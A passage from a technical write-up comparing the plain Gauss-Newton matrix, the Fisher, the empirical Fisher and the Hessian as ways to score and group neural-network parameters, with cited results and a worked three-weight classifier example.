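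Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so this change has a Fisher score of zero. Under the plain matrix, adding 0.01 to every logit of a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary scores 5, about as much as raising a single token's logit by 2.2. Researchers can remove this effect by subtracting the mean logit from every logit before they compute the Jacobian.

Even after subtracting the mean, the plain matrix gives unlikely tokens too much weight. Raising the logit of a token with probability one in a million by 1 scores about 0.000001 under the Fisher and 1 under the plain matrix. Suppose a parameter change moves all 50,000 logits by independent amounts of similar size. The ten most likely tokens then contribute only about 0.02% of the plain score, even if together they have 99% of the probability.

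### How confidence changes the ranking

The effect of confidence is easiest to see in a network with one output logit u, which gives the first of two classes the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). M is then a single number, p(1 − p) for the Fisher and 1 for the plain matrix.

| Probability p | Logit u | Fisher weight | Plain weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.982 | 4 | 0.018 | 1 |
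| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 1 |

Under the Fisher, the same change in the logit therefore counts about 250 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.999.

This can reverse the ranking of two parameters. Suppose the network outputs p = 0.5 on half of its inputs and p = 0.999 on the other half. Changing parameter a by one unit moves the logit by 1 on the first half only, and changing b by one unit moves it by 5 on the second half only. The plain matrix gives a a score of 0.5 and b a score of 12.5, while the Fisher gives them 0.125 and 0.0125.

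In an accurate classifier, a few uncertain inputs can dominate the averaged Fisher. If 990 of 1,000 inputs have p = 0.999 and the other 10 have p = 0.5, those 10 inputs have 72% of the total Fisher weight. If the logit is about equally sensitive to the parameters on every input, the leading eigenvectors of F will mostly reflect those 10 inputs, which are 1% of the data.

One argument for this weighting is that changes to confident predictions often make no practical difference. For example, raising the logit from 7 to 8 raises the probability from 0.9991 to 0.9997. Without the weighting, a direction that makes only this change can score as high as one that turns an even guess into a clear preference.

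However, confident behaviour may be exactly what a researcher wants to explain. For example, a language model may give a closing bracket nearly all the probability because it reliably tracks open brackets. The more reliable this mechanism is, the less weight the Fisher gives to the inputs where it works. Matena and Raffel report that earlier studies that clustered gradients used only tokens the model predicted correctly and confidently. An averaged Fisher would have given little weight to the behaviours those studies examined.

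A mechanism can also be important despite a low Fisher score, because the score describes only small changes. If removing a mechanism lowered the logit from 6.9 to 0, the probability would fall from 0.999 to 0.5 and the KL divergence would be 0.69. Half the Fisher score, which approximates the divergence for small changes, is only 0.024. The large logit protects the prediction from small disturbances, so the weights that produce it can have low scores even though the prediction depends on them.

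Rescaling each input's matrix reduces the effect of confidence. Matena and Raffel divide each input's Fisher by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, because inputs with large Fisher matrices, which are usually atypical, would otherwise dominate their method. With one logit, the Fisher for a single input is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the logit, and the rescaled matrix is ggᵀ/‖g‖². The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so confident and uncertain inputs count equally. However, the size of g cancels too, so the rescaled matrix no longer shows on which inputs the parameters move the logit most. With more than two classes, rescaling doesn't change the relative weights of the tokens within each input.

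For a language model, we think the unlikely tokens are a good reason not to use the plain matrix on the full set of logits. The arguments about confidence are more evenly balanced. Someone who uses the Fisher could compute separate matrices for confident and uncertain inputs to check whether the uncertain ones determine the groups.

### The behavioural loss and its Hessian

Bushnaq and colleagues make the same choice in their behavioural loss. They avoided the training loss partly because different functions can have the same average loss. Suppose one classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one example and 0.6 on another, and a second classifier swaps these probabilities. Both have an average cross-entropy of 0.31, but their predictions differ. With two classes, the average KL divergence between them is 0.27.

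Their other reason is that trained networks are often not at a minimum of the training loss. This matters because their approach builds on singular learning theory, which studies how quickly the region of low loss around a minimum shrinks as the permitted loss decreases. The measure they wanted to use is well defined only at a local minimum.

Matveev and colleagues' derivation for squared distance extends to any smooth measure D(z, z*) of how far the new logits z are from the original logits z*. The behavioural loss is the average of D over inputs, and its Hessian is

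average of Jᵀ(∇²D)J + average of Σᵢ (∂D/∂zᵢ) ∇²zᵢ.

At the original weights D is at its minimum, so every ∂D/∂zᵢ is zero and the second average is zero too. The Hessian is therefore exactly a Gauss-Newton matrix with M = ∇²D, even if the network predicts the labels badly.

If D is half the squared distance between outputs, we get the plain matrix, as before. If D is KL(p‖q), ∂D/∂z is q − p and ∇²D at the original weights is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which gives the Fisher. Choosing between the two matrices therefore means choosing how to measure the distance between outputs.

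Bushnaq and colleagues call their use of squared distance arbitrary. They require only that D is never negative and is zero exactly when the outputs agree on every input. This requirement doesn't guarantee a useful score. The fourth power of the distance also meets it, but has a second derivative of zero at the original outputs, so every parameter change would score zero.

The matrix also depends on whether D is the squared distance between logits or between probabilities. In the one-logit example, using probabilities gives each input a weight of p²(1 − p)², which is about 63,000 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.999. This favours uncertain inputs far more than the Fisher does. Matveev and colleagues use the logits for their MNIST classifiers but measure recovered performance by accuracy, so ordering the directions by the Fisher might change how many of them their classifiers need.

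The Hessian and Gauss-Newton differ because they are second derivatives of different losses. The Hessian of the cross-entropy training loss includes R, while the Hessian of the KL behavioural loss on the same inputs is the GGN of that training loss, so a paper that reports results for "the Hessian" needs to specify the loss.

A behavioural loss measures departures from the original network's behaviour, so it penalises even changes that correct the network's mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues mention transformers trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, in which removing some parts improves the training loss but increases the behavioural loss. They propose ignoring sufficiently small departures as noise, but leave open how to choose the threshold. The training loss is better for finding weights that harm performance, and the behavioural loss is better for describing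 what the network currently does.

### Error whitening: Gauss-Newton without the loss's curvature

Best McKay and colleagues argue for the plain matrix on grounds other than interpretability. Newton's method multiplies the loss gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, and Gauss-Newton methods use the inverse of a Gauss-Newton matrix instead. The argument starts from the observation that Gauss-Newton methods often train networks better than Newton's method, which is surprising if the Gauss-Newton matrix is only an approximation to the Hessian that takes less compute.

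The paper explains this by how each step changes the network's outputs. Stack the Jacobians of all training examples into one matrix J. A small gradient-descent step then changes the outputs in proportion to −JJᵀ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. Some errors therefore shrink much faster than others because of how the weights happen to produce the outputs. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the plain matrix replaces JJᵀ with a projection onto the output changes that the weights can produce, which removes these differences in speed. The paper calls this error whitening.

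The GGN removes the same differences but also rescales the step by the inverse of the loss's curvature at the outputs. Error whitening does not require this curvature, so Best McKay and colleagues leave it out and define their Gauss-Newton matrix as the average of JᵀJ for any loss. They recommend treating Gauss-Newton methods as distinct from Newton's method.

The comparison of the matrices used a regression task with two loss functions, and MNIST with cross-entropy. The log-cosh loss behaves like squared error when errors are small.

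| Matrix used for training | Mean squared error, quartic loss | Mean squared error, log-cosh loss | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gauss-Newton | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 98.1% |
| GGN | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 84.9% |
| Hessian | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.4% |

Which Gauss-Newton matrix worked better depended on the loss. The GGN was far better with the quartic loss, the two were about equal with log-cosh, and the plain matrix was better with cross-entropy. On MNIST, the GGN reached about 90% accuracy in around ten steps and then got worse. Best McKay and colleagues attribute the decline to the eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ, which approach zero as predictions become confident and make the inverse numerically unstable.

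All this evidence concerns optimization, and the instability does not carry over to finding a leading subspace. An optimizer divides by the eigenvalues, so the smallest ones can produce the largest steps. Finding a leading subspace means selecting the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which requires no inverse, so a direction with an eigenvalue near zero just gets a low score. The collapse on MNIST is therefore not a reason to avoid the Fisher when grouping parameters.

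One of their measurements is more relevant to grouping. At two points while training an MNIST network, they computed how a step with each matrix would change the outputs, starting from the same weights. The cosine similarity between the plain and GGN output changes was 0.76 when the network was 75% accurate and 0.56 when it was 85% accurate. This fits the expectation that M matters more as predictions become confident, but the unstable inverse may explain part of the difference.

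## Fisher and empirical Fisher: whose labels are used

The Fisher (F) uses labels drawn from the model's predictions, while the empirical Fisher (EF) uses the dataset's labels. Researchers often use EF in place of F, partly because it is easier to code. Substituting EF changes how much each example counts and which directions count for each example, so it can change the parameter groups.

### Why more data does not turn EF into F

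Kunstner and colleagues point out that EF, despite its name, is not a sampling estimate of F, because such an estimate would need labels drawn from the model's predicted distribution. EF uses the dataset's labels, so adding examples brings it closer to an average over the true distribution of labels, which may differ from the model's.

*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which a model estimates the mean of a set of vectors by minimizing half the average squared distance to them. This is equivalent to assuming that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. At the best estimate, F and the Hessian both equal the identity matrix, but EF equals the covariance matrix of the data. If the data have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the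 second, EF gives the coordinates scores of 4 and 0.25, while F gives both a score of 1, and collecting more data does not remove this difference.

### One name for several matrices

Papers use these names inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell which matrix each one used. Matveev and colleagues call the plain Gauss-Newton matrix an "empirical Fisher information matrix" in the overview of their geometry appendix, although it is the exact Fisher of their Gaussian model. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free*, define both F and EF and then write "Fisher" for the diagonal of EF. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses "diagonal Fisher" for squared gradients at the dataset's labels and treats the "empirical Fisher" as an alternative. Thomas and colleagues avoid the term "empirical Fisher" because they think it wrongly implies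 an approximation to F.

| Source | Name | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Work close to statistics | Fisher | F, averaged over the true distribution of inputs |
| Work close to statistics | empirical Fisher | F, averaged over the dataset's inputs |
| Kunstner and colleagues | empirical Fisher | EF |
| Thomas and colleagues | uncentered covariance of the gradients | EF |
| Matveev and colleagues | empirical Fisher information matrix | plain Gauss-Newton |
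| Li and colleagues | Fisher | diagonal of EF |
| *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* | diagonal Fisher | diagonal of EF |

The formula is more reliable than the name, because it shows where the labels come from.

### The argument that EF is a Gauss-Newton matrix

One of the two arguments for using EF that Kunstner and colleagues examine is that EF is itself a generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, with the loss split into inner and outer functions at a different point. Let q be the probability the model gives to the dataset's label, so the loss is −log q. If the inner function is q and the outer function is −log q, the outer function's second derivative with respect to q is 1/q², so the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average of (1/q²)∇q∇qᵀ. Since ∇log q = ∇q/q, this equals the average of ∇log q ∇log qᵀ, which is EF.

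Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but reply that splitting the loss at q removes what makes Gauss-Newton matrices useful. When the loss is split at the logits, the omitted term is R, which vanishes when the predictions match the labels. Splitting at q instead leaves out a term containing the outer function's gradient, −1/q. The size of this gradient is never below 1, so even a perfect fit does not make it zero. They therefore propose a stricter definition of the GGN, which requires that the outer gradient can reach zero.

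For example, suppose a classifier has one logit, which is linear in the parameters, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. The Hessian and F both weight this example by 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999, while EF weights it by 0.001² = 0.000001. EF therefore underestimates this example's curvature by 99.9%.

### The argument that EF approaches F when the model fits well

The other argument is that EF approaches F when the model fits the data well. This is true if the labels follow the model's predicted distribution, the same condition that makes the residual term R average to zero. Kunstner and colleagues note that this requires a model that can represent the true label distribution and enough data to learn it.

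A model can be accurate and still misrepresent the distribution. Kunstner and colleagues trained logistic regression on 1,000 points from two Gaussian classes, for which the model is correct if both classes have the same covariance. When the covariances differed, EF approximated F poorly even at the minimum of the loss, although accuracy was at least 85%, compared with 73% for the correct model. The 73% may be an error, since we calculate that the distributions listed for the correct model allow about 84%, but the incorrect models would still be at least as accurate.

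They also fitted straight lines to artificial data. In one case, the noise had variance 2 but the model assumed 1, so EF is about twice F, which changes no groups. In another, the true relation was y = x + x²/2 plus noise, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the best-fitting line, we can calculate that F gives the slope and the intercept a score of 1 each, while EF gives them 3.5 and 1.5. EF ranks the slope first because the line's errors are largest at extreme values of x, where the slope has the most influence.

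Large networks are flexible enough to represent most label distributions, but they can also fit their training labels almost perfectly. The gradient on each example is then close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that if each training input has one fixed label, the model can match the label distribution only by giving that label a probability of 1. A softmax classifier would need infinitely large weights to do this. The argument is weaker for a language model, because its training data can contain the same short text followed by different tokens.

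### How similar F and EF are in trained networks

Thomas and colleagues bound the squared distance between F and EF by a constant times the chi-squared divergence between the true distribution and the model's. This divergence sums the squared difference between each label's true and predicted probability, divided by the predicted probability, so it can be large even when the loss is close to its minimum. For example, predicting 0.0001 for a label with a true probability of 0.01 raises the expected loss by 0.036 and gives a divergence of 0.98. Predicting 0.37 for a label with a true probability of 0.5 raises the loss by about the same amount but gives a divergence of only 0.07.

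They also computed the matrices exactly for small networks trained on images from three datasets, shrunk to 7 × 7 grey pixels. For some networks, F and EF eventually coincided on the training data, but for others they were far apart even when the training loss was low. Most of the difference was in scale. The cosine similarity between the matrices became very high early in training, while EF stayed larger overall. A difference in scale alone would not affect the leading subspace. But cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, so a high value is weak evidence that the matrices agree in directions with small eigenvalues.

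Zhang and colleagues compared the Hessian of the training loss with the covariance of the training gradients, which is proportional to EF near a minimum. They took the 100 leading eigenvectors of the Hessian for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly EF mixes them. The average normalized off-diagonal entry was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation. The mixing was strongest among the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so the leading subspaces are similar but not identical.

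Within single fully connected layers, they found that the gradient covariance along a Hessian eigenvector was roughly proportional to its eigenvalue raised to a power, which was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With a power of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the EF score. The order of directions within a layer stays nearly the same, but a cutoff set at a fixed share of the total score keeps fewer of them. The power also differed between layers, so EF can rank directions from different layers in a different order than the Hessian does.

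The weights on individual examples may explain why the loss matters. When a one-logit classifier gives the correct class a probability q close to 1, F weights the example by about 1 − q and EF weights it by (1 − q)², roughly the square of the F weight. With squared error, F weights every example equally. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern when they replaced each example's largest curvature eigenvalue with the average over examples. The power fell towards 1 for cross-entropy but hardly changed for squared error, and they do not settle why.

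### How errors weight the examples

With one logit, the weight that each matrix gives an example depends only on the probability of the dataset's label.

| Probability of the dataset's label | Fisher weight | EF weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

F gives little weight to confident predictions, whether they are right or wrong. EF gives far less weight than F to confident correct predictions, and the most weight to confident errors. A mislabelled image can therefore count about a million times as much in EF as a correctly labelled one that the network classifies with the same confidence.

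Suppose a classifier gives its preferred class a probability of 0.999 on each of 1,000 images, and one of the images has the wrong label. That image has 99.9% of the total weight in EF but 0.1% in F. The total weight is the same in both matrices because the observed error rate of one in 1,000 matches the rate implied by the classifier's probabilities. But the leading eigenvector of EF will mostly reflect what the network computes on the mislabelled image.

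Tokens to which a language model assigns low probability correspond to the mislabelled image. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the large contributions from unlikely tokens and the small contributions from likely ones average out to F over enough text. They don't average out on text that the model has memorized, because the actual next token nearly always has a high probability. Computing EF on memorized text to find the weights that reproduce it would therefore give those weights very low scores. More generally, a behaviour contributes less to EF the better the network has learned it.

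### One direction per example

For a single example, the empirical Fisher score of a small parameter change is the squared relative change in the probability of the dataset's label. The score does not depend on how the change redistributes probability among the other labels.

Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the dataset's label is the first class. A parameter change that raises the second logit by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.2 moves about 0.02 of probability from the third class to the second. The probability of the first class stays the same to first order, so the empirical Fisher score is zero, while the Fisher score is 0.006.

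If a direction has a Fisher score of zero, its EF score on the same examples is also zero. To prove this, we compare the ranges of the two output metrics. The range of a matrix is the set of vectors it can produce. For a symmetric M with no negative eigenvalues, a logit change v has vᵀMv = 0 exactly when v is orthogonal to the range of M.

For F, vᵀMv is the variance of the entries of v under the predicted probabilities. These probabilities are all positive, so the variance is zero only if all entries of v are equal. The range of F's output metric is therefore the set of all vectors whose entries sum to zero. The range for EF is the line spanned by p − y, which lies inside the range for F because the entries of p and y both sum to 1. Any logit change orthogonal to the range for F is thus also orthogonal to the range for EF. The Fisher score of a parameter change d is an average of nonnegative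 terms, so if it is zero, every term is zero, and the EF score is zero too.

A direction with a small but nonzero Fisher score can have a large EF score. The dataset's label is one of the labels that F averages over, so on a single example the EF score is at most the Fisher score divided by q, the probability the model assigns to that label. This bound is about 1.1 times the Fisher score if q is 0.9 and 1,000 times if q is 0.001.

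The difference in rank can be large. On the 10,000 MNIST images that Matveev and colleagues used, F could give nonzero scores to at most 90,000 directions, and EF to at most 10,000. In their widest network, EF would give a score of zero to at least 142,970 of the 152,970 directions. Many of those directions could still change the network's predictions.

### When the spread of gradients is the right question

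EF measures how strongly individual examples' gradients would move the weights in each direction if training continued. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that "empirical Fisher" may be a historical misnomer for the second moment of the gradient, and that optimizers based on EF may work because they adapt to gradient noise rather than curvature.

The Takeuchi information criterion uses both H and EF to estimate how much higher a model's loss will be on new data than on its training data. It is the trace of H⁻¹ times EF, divided by the number of training examples. H measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, and EF measures how much the gradients vary between examples. Thomas and colleagues found that, across many small networks, the criterion predicted the gap in loss much better than the trace of the Hessian did, and that replacing H with F made almost no difference. They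 computed the matrices on test data, so they tested the formula but did not show how to predict the gap without held-out examples.

For grouping parameters, EF suits questions about training, such as which weights a mislabelled example would change or which examples would push the weights in the same direction. Methods that cluster gradients address questions like the second. We think F is better for studying what the network currently computes, because its scores do not depend on whether the dataset's labels match the network's predictions.

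### Computing F

One can compute F exactly by taking a gradient for every class and weighting the gradient's outer product by that class's predicted probability. This is practical for ten classes but not for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Kunstner and colleagues recommend computing J once per input and using JᵀMJ instead. Methods that only need products of J and Jᵀ with vectors, such as the eigenvector computation of Matveev and colleagues, can multiply by diag(p) − ppᵀ between the two products with little extra computation.

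Drawing one label per input from the model's predictions takes about as much computation as EF and gives the Fisher on average, but the estimate can be noisy. With one logit and a confidence of 0.999, the weight is 0.998 once in 1,000 draws and 0.000001 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 32 times its mean. Reducing the error in the average weight to 10% would take about 100,000 draws. Drawing more labels for the same inputs reduces this noise, an option EF does not offer.

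Some implementations always use the model's most likely label instead of drawing one from its predictions. Kunstner and colleagues warn that this biases the estimate of the Fisher. For squared error, the most likely output is the network's own output, so the gradient is always zero. For a confident classifier, the estimate gives almost no weight to well-learned examples, as the empirical Fisher does.

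Squaring gradients after combining them across a batch causes another error. Standard software returns the sum or average of the gradients in a batch, while the diagonals of F and EF require squaring each example's gradient first. Suppose the gradients for one parameter have mean m and mean square s. For a batch of b independent examples, the squared sum divided by b is on average

s + (b − 1)m².

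If the labels come from the model's predictions, the mean gradient m is zero and the result is still correct on average. With the dataset's labels, m is zero only at a minimum of the loss, and elsewhere a batch of 128 adds a term of 127m². Combining the gradients also hides which inputs a parameter matters for, so this approach is unsuitable for methods that need per-example matrices.

### Comparisons in practice

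The studies that swap one matrix for another in an application use only the diagonals, which score individual weights, not directions. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several diagonals in elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on new tasks without losing performance on old ones. The method penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its diagonal entry, computed on the earlier tasks.

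He split MNIST and CIFAR-10 each into five two-class tasks and trained every variant with 30 random seeds. The table gives the final accuracy, with standard errors, at the best penalty strength, and the training time on CIFAR-10.

| Diagonal | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| F, exact, on 500 examples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
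| F, one sampled label per input | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| EF | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| EF, squared after combining batches of 128 | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

On CIFAR-10, exact F beat EF by 1.6 percentage points. Van de Ven considers this a substantial improvement and recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. We find the result suggestive but not conclusive, because the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. The best penalty strength also varied between the diagonals, sometimes by orders of magnitude, so copying it from one implementation to another could do more harm than the choice of labels.

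Using two classes per task also makes the test easier for EF. With two classes, p − y always lies along (1, −1), so F and EF have the same single direction for each input and differ only in how much weight they give that input. A test with more classes would also show the effect of the directions that EF leaves out.

The "Fisher" in *Fishers for Free* is the diagonal of EF, so the paper does not compare F with EF. Li and colleagues asked whether the running average of squared batch gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores could replace this diagonal. The stored values worked about as well in six settings, including model merging, weight pruning and elastic weight consolidation. Computing the EF diagonal took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, while loading the stored values took less than a second.

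They then used elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-100 to separate the sources of error. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 76.0% with the EF diagonal, 75.4% when they squared the summed gradients, and 75.3% with Adam's stored values. It fell to 61.5% when they used the stored values without adjusting the penalty strength. A scale error like this would not affect a ranking of the weights.

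## One small network grouped four ways

A network with three weights is enough to show the effects of confidence, labels and the residual term R together. It is a classifier with two classes and one logit,

z = a·b·x₁ + c·x₂,

and it gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The first input feature, x₁, passes through a and b in sequence, and the second passes through c alone. We set a = b = 2 and c = 0, and use the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all with label 1.

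We chose these weights for illustration. They are not a minimum of the summed cross-entropy loss, which has none, because raising c or the product ab always lowers it. The gradient of the loss with respect to (a, b, c) is (−0.072, −0.072, −0.518), so further training would mainly raise c. Equal values of a and b are still plausible for a trained network. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, so weights that start equal stay equal.

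We compare three directions of length one:

- the path direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, in which a and b rise together;
- the rescaling direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, in which a rises and b falls;
- the c direction, (0, 0, 1).

A step of 0.1 along the path raises the probability of label 1 from 0.982 to 0.986 on the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1). A step of 0.1 in c raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.525 on (0, 1) and from 0.982 to 0.984 on (1, 1). A step of 0.1 in the rescaling direction changes the product ab from 4 to 3.995, so it hardly affects any prediction.

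### The quantities for each input

The Jacobian has one row, J = (b·x₁, a·x₁, x₂), and the output metric M is a single number. The only nonzero second derivative of the logit is ∂²z/∂a∂b = x₁.

| | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Probability p of label 1 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Jacobian J | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| M, plain Gauss-Newton | 1 | 1 | 1 |
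| M, Fisher and GGN: p(1 − p) | 0.0177 | 0.25 | 0.0177 |
| M, EF: (p − y)² | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| Error p − y | −0.018 | −0.5 | −0.018 |
| ∂²z/∂a∂b | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For two classes, the curvature formula in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the Fisher's M as the product of the two class probabilities, so changing a label does not change M.

### Scores and leading eigenvectors

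We sum the matrices over the three inputs instead of averaging them. This triples every score but does not change the eigenvectors.

J times the rescaling direction is zero on every input, so the direction scores zero under plain Gauss-Newton, the Fisher and EF. Its score under R is nonzero, but because a = b, R does not mix it with the other two directions. The rescaling direction is therefore an eigenvector of all four matrices, and we only need to work out how each matrix combines the path and c.

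The path direction moves the logit at a rate of 2√2, or about 2.83, on (1, 0) and (1, 1). The c direction moves it at a rate of 1 on (0, 1) and (1, 1). If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the values of M for the three inputs in the order of the table, then

path score = 8(m₁ + m₃), c score = m₂ + m₃, cross term = 2.83m₃.

The cross term comes only from (1, 1), the one input on which both directions affect the logit.

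To get the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, we add R to the Fisher. Let S = −0.036 be the sum of the errors on (1, 0) and (1, 1). R adds S to the path score, subtracts S from the rescaling score, and leaves the c score and the cross term unchanged.

For a path score A, a c score B and a cross term C, the larger eigenvalue is

λ = (A + B)/2 + √(((A − B)/2)² + C²),

and its eigenvector is proportional to (C, λ − A). The plain matrix has A = 16, B = 2 and C² = 8, so λ = 9 + √57 = 16.55. The eigenvector is proportional to (2.83, 0.55), which becomes (0.98, 0.19) at length one. These two numbers are its loadings on the path and on c.

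The table also shows what happens when the label of (1, 1) changes from 1 to 0 and the weights stay the same.

| Matrix | Label of (1, 1) | Path score | c score | Cross term | Largest eigenvalue | Loadings on path and c | Rescaling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gauss-Newton | 1 or 0 | 16 | 2 | 2.83 | 16.55 | 0.98, 0.19 | 0 |
| Fisher and GGN | 1 or 0 | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.050 | 0.326 | 0.76, 0.65 | 0 |
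| EF | 1 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0 |
| Hessian of the cross-entropy loss | 1 | 0.247 | 0.268 | 0.050 | 0.308 | 0.63, 0.78 | 0.036 |
| EF | 0 | 7.72 | 1.21 | 2.73 | 8.71 | 0.94, 0.34 | 0 |
| Hessian of the cross-entropy loss | 0 | 1.247 | 0.268 | 0.050 | 1.25 | 1.00, 0.05 | −0.964 |

Suppose a researcher takes each matrix's leading eigenvector as the first parameter group, using the same network, inputs and original labels throughout. With the plain matrix, the group is mostly the path, with a little of c. With either the Fisher or the Hessian, the group combines the path and c, and with the empirical Fisher it is c alone.

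### Confidence weighting: from the path to a merged group

The path ranks first under the plain matrix because it moves the logit further and does so on two inputs. Its effect is 2.83 on each, and the squares add up to a score of 16. The effect of c is 1 on each of two inputs, so its score is 2. The network's confidence on those inputs doesn't change either score.

*Complete-SVD* (2026), a method for compressing language models, also uses a matrix without confidence weighting, built from the logits' derivatives with respect to a layer's output.

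The Fisher gives 88% of the total weight to (0, 1), the only input for which the network's prediction is uncertain. The path has no effect on the output for this input, so its score is 57 times lower than under the plain matrix, while the score of c is only about 7 times lower. The two scores are then almost equal, at 0.283 and 0.268.

The Fisher merges the path and c because of this near tie. The cross term is only 0.050, but that is large compared with the 0.015 difference between the scores, so the leading eigenvector mixes the two. The second eigenvector (eigenvalue 0.225, loadings 0.65 and −0.76) also mixes them, so neither group isolates the path.

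We would not read this merged group as evidence of a single mechanism, because eigenvectors are unstable when eigenvalues are close. Adding a second copy of (0, 1) to the data would change the leading eigenvector's loadings to 0.20 and 0.98, making it nearly c alone, while adding a second copy of (1, 0) would change them to 0.96 and 0.28, making it mostly the path.

Making the network more confident also breaks the tie. If a and b both rose to 3, the logit on (1, 0) and (1, 1) would be 9. The path's plain score would rise from 16 to 36, but its Fisher score would fall from 0.283 to 0.004. The Fisher would then select only c, as EF already does, and the path would drop out of the first group because training had strengthened it.

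### Error weighting: c alone, then the path

For a correctly labelled example whose label has probability p, the EF weight is the Fisher weight times (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.982 this factor is about 1/55, so the path's score falls from 0.283 to 0.005. At p = 0.5 the factor is 1, and the score of c hardly changes. Under the EF, the input (0, 1) has 99.7% of the total weight.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in a classifier's last layer, calls it gradient vanishing, and concludes that the scores underestimate weights that are crucial to correct classification. In our example, the path produces both of the network's confident correct predictions, yet it is absent from EF's first group. The only weight in that group, c, is currently zero and contributes nothing to any prediction, but its score measures the effect of a small change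 in c.

When the label of (1, 1) changes to 0, the error on that input becomes 0.982 and its EF weight rises from 0.0003 to 0.964, or 79% of the new total. The leading eigenvector, previously c alone, now has loadings of 0.94 and 0.34, almost the same as the direction of J for (1, 1), whose loadings are 0.94 and 0.33. EF's first group is now essentially the gradient of one mislabelled example, and it includes c because that example happens to use both features. The Fisher does not change, because it does not use the dataset's labels.

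Martens considers EF considerably less useful than the Fisher as a curvature matrix for optimization, and the path illustrates why. With the original labels, the curvature of the loss along the path is 0.247. The Fisher gives 0.283, but EF gives 0.005, which is far too low. After the label change, the curvature is 1.247 and EF gives 7.72, which is far too high. Because it leaves out R, the Fisher is well below the curvature in this case. Kunstner and colleagues worry that researchers who use EF in place of the Hessian to examine a network's properties may reach wrong conclusions. With the original labels here, such researchers would conclude that the loss is almost flat along the path.

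### The residual term: a small correction, then a large one

With the original labels, R lowers the path's score by 0.036, from 0.283 to 0.247. The drop is only 13%, but it exceeds the 0.015 difference between the Fisher scores of the path and c, so the path moves from just above c to just below it. The leading eigenvector turns by about 10 degrees, and c now has the larger loading. The merged group therefore has the same cause under the Hessian as under the Fisher, and R changes only the relative loadings within it.

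After the label change, R determines the result. The error on (1, 1) rises by exactly 1, from −0.018 to 0.982. Because the second derivative ∂²z/∂a∂b is 1 for that input, the path's score rises by the same amount, to 1.247, and the rescaling score falls by the same amount, to −0.964. Nothing else in the Hessian changes. The path's score is now so much higher than c's that the cross term has little effect, and the path forms a group almost by itself.

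After the label change, EF and the Hessian both put the path first, but for different reasons. EF multiplies the first derivatives on (1, 1) by a much larger weight, which also raises the score of c and the cross term. The Hessian adds an interaction between a and b that does not involve c, so c has a loading of only 0.05 under the Hessian, compared with 0.34 under EF.

The Fisher does not include this interaction under either label because R averages to zero over labels drawn from the model, as Dauphin and colleagues also note.

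Grouping by the Hessian also ignores most of the effect that a small change has on the loss here, because the weights are not at a minimum. After the label change, if a and b are lowered together by a step of 0.1 along the path, the gradient term reduces the loss by about 0.27 and the second-order term adds back only 0.006.

### The rescaling direction

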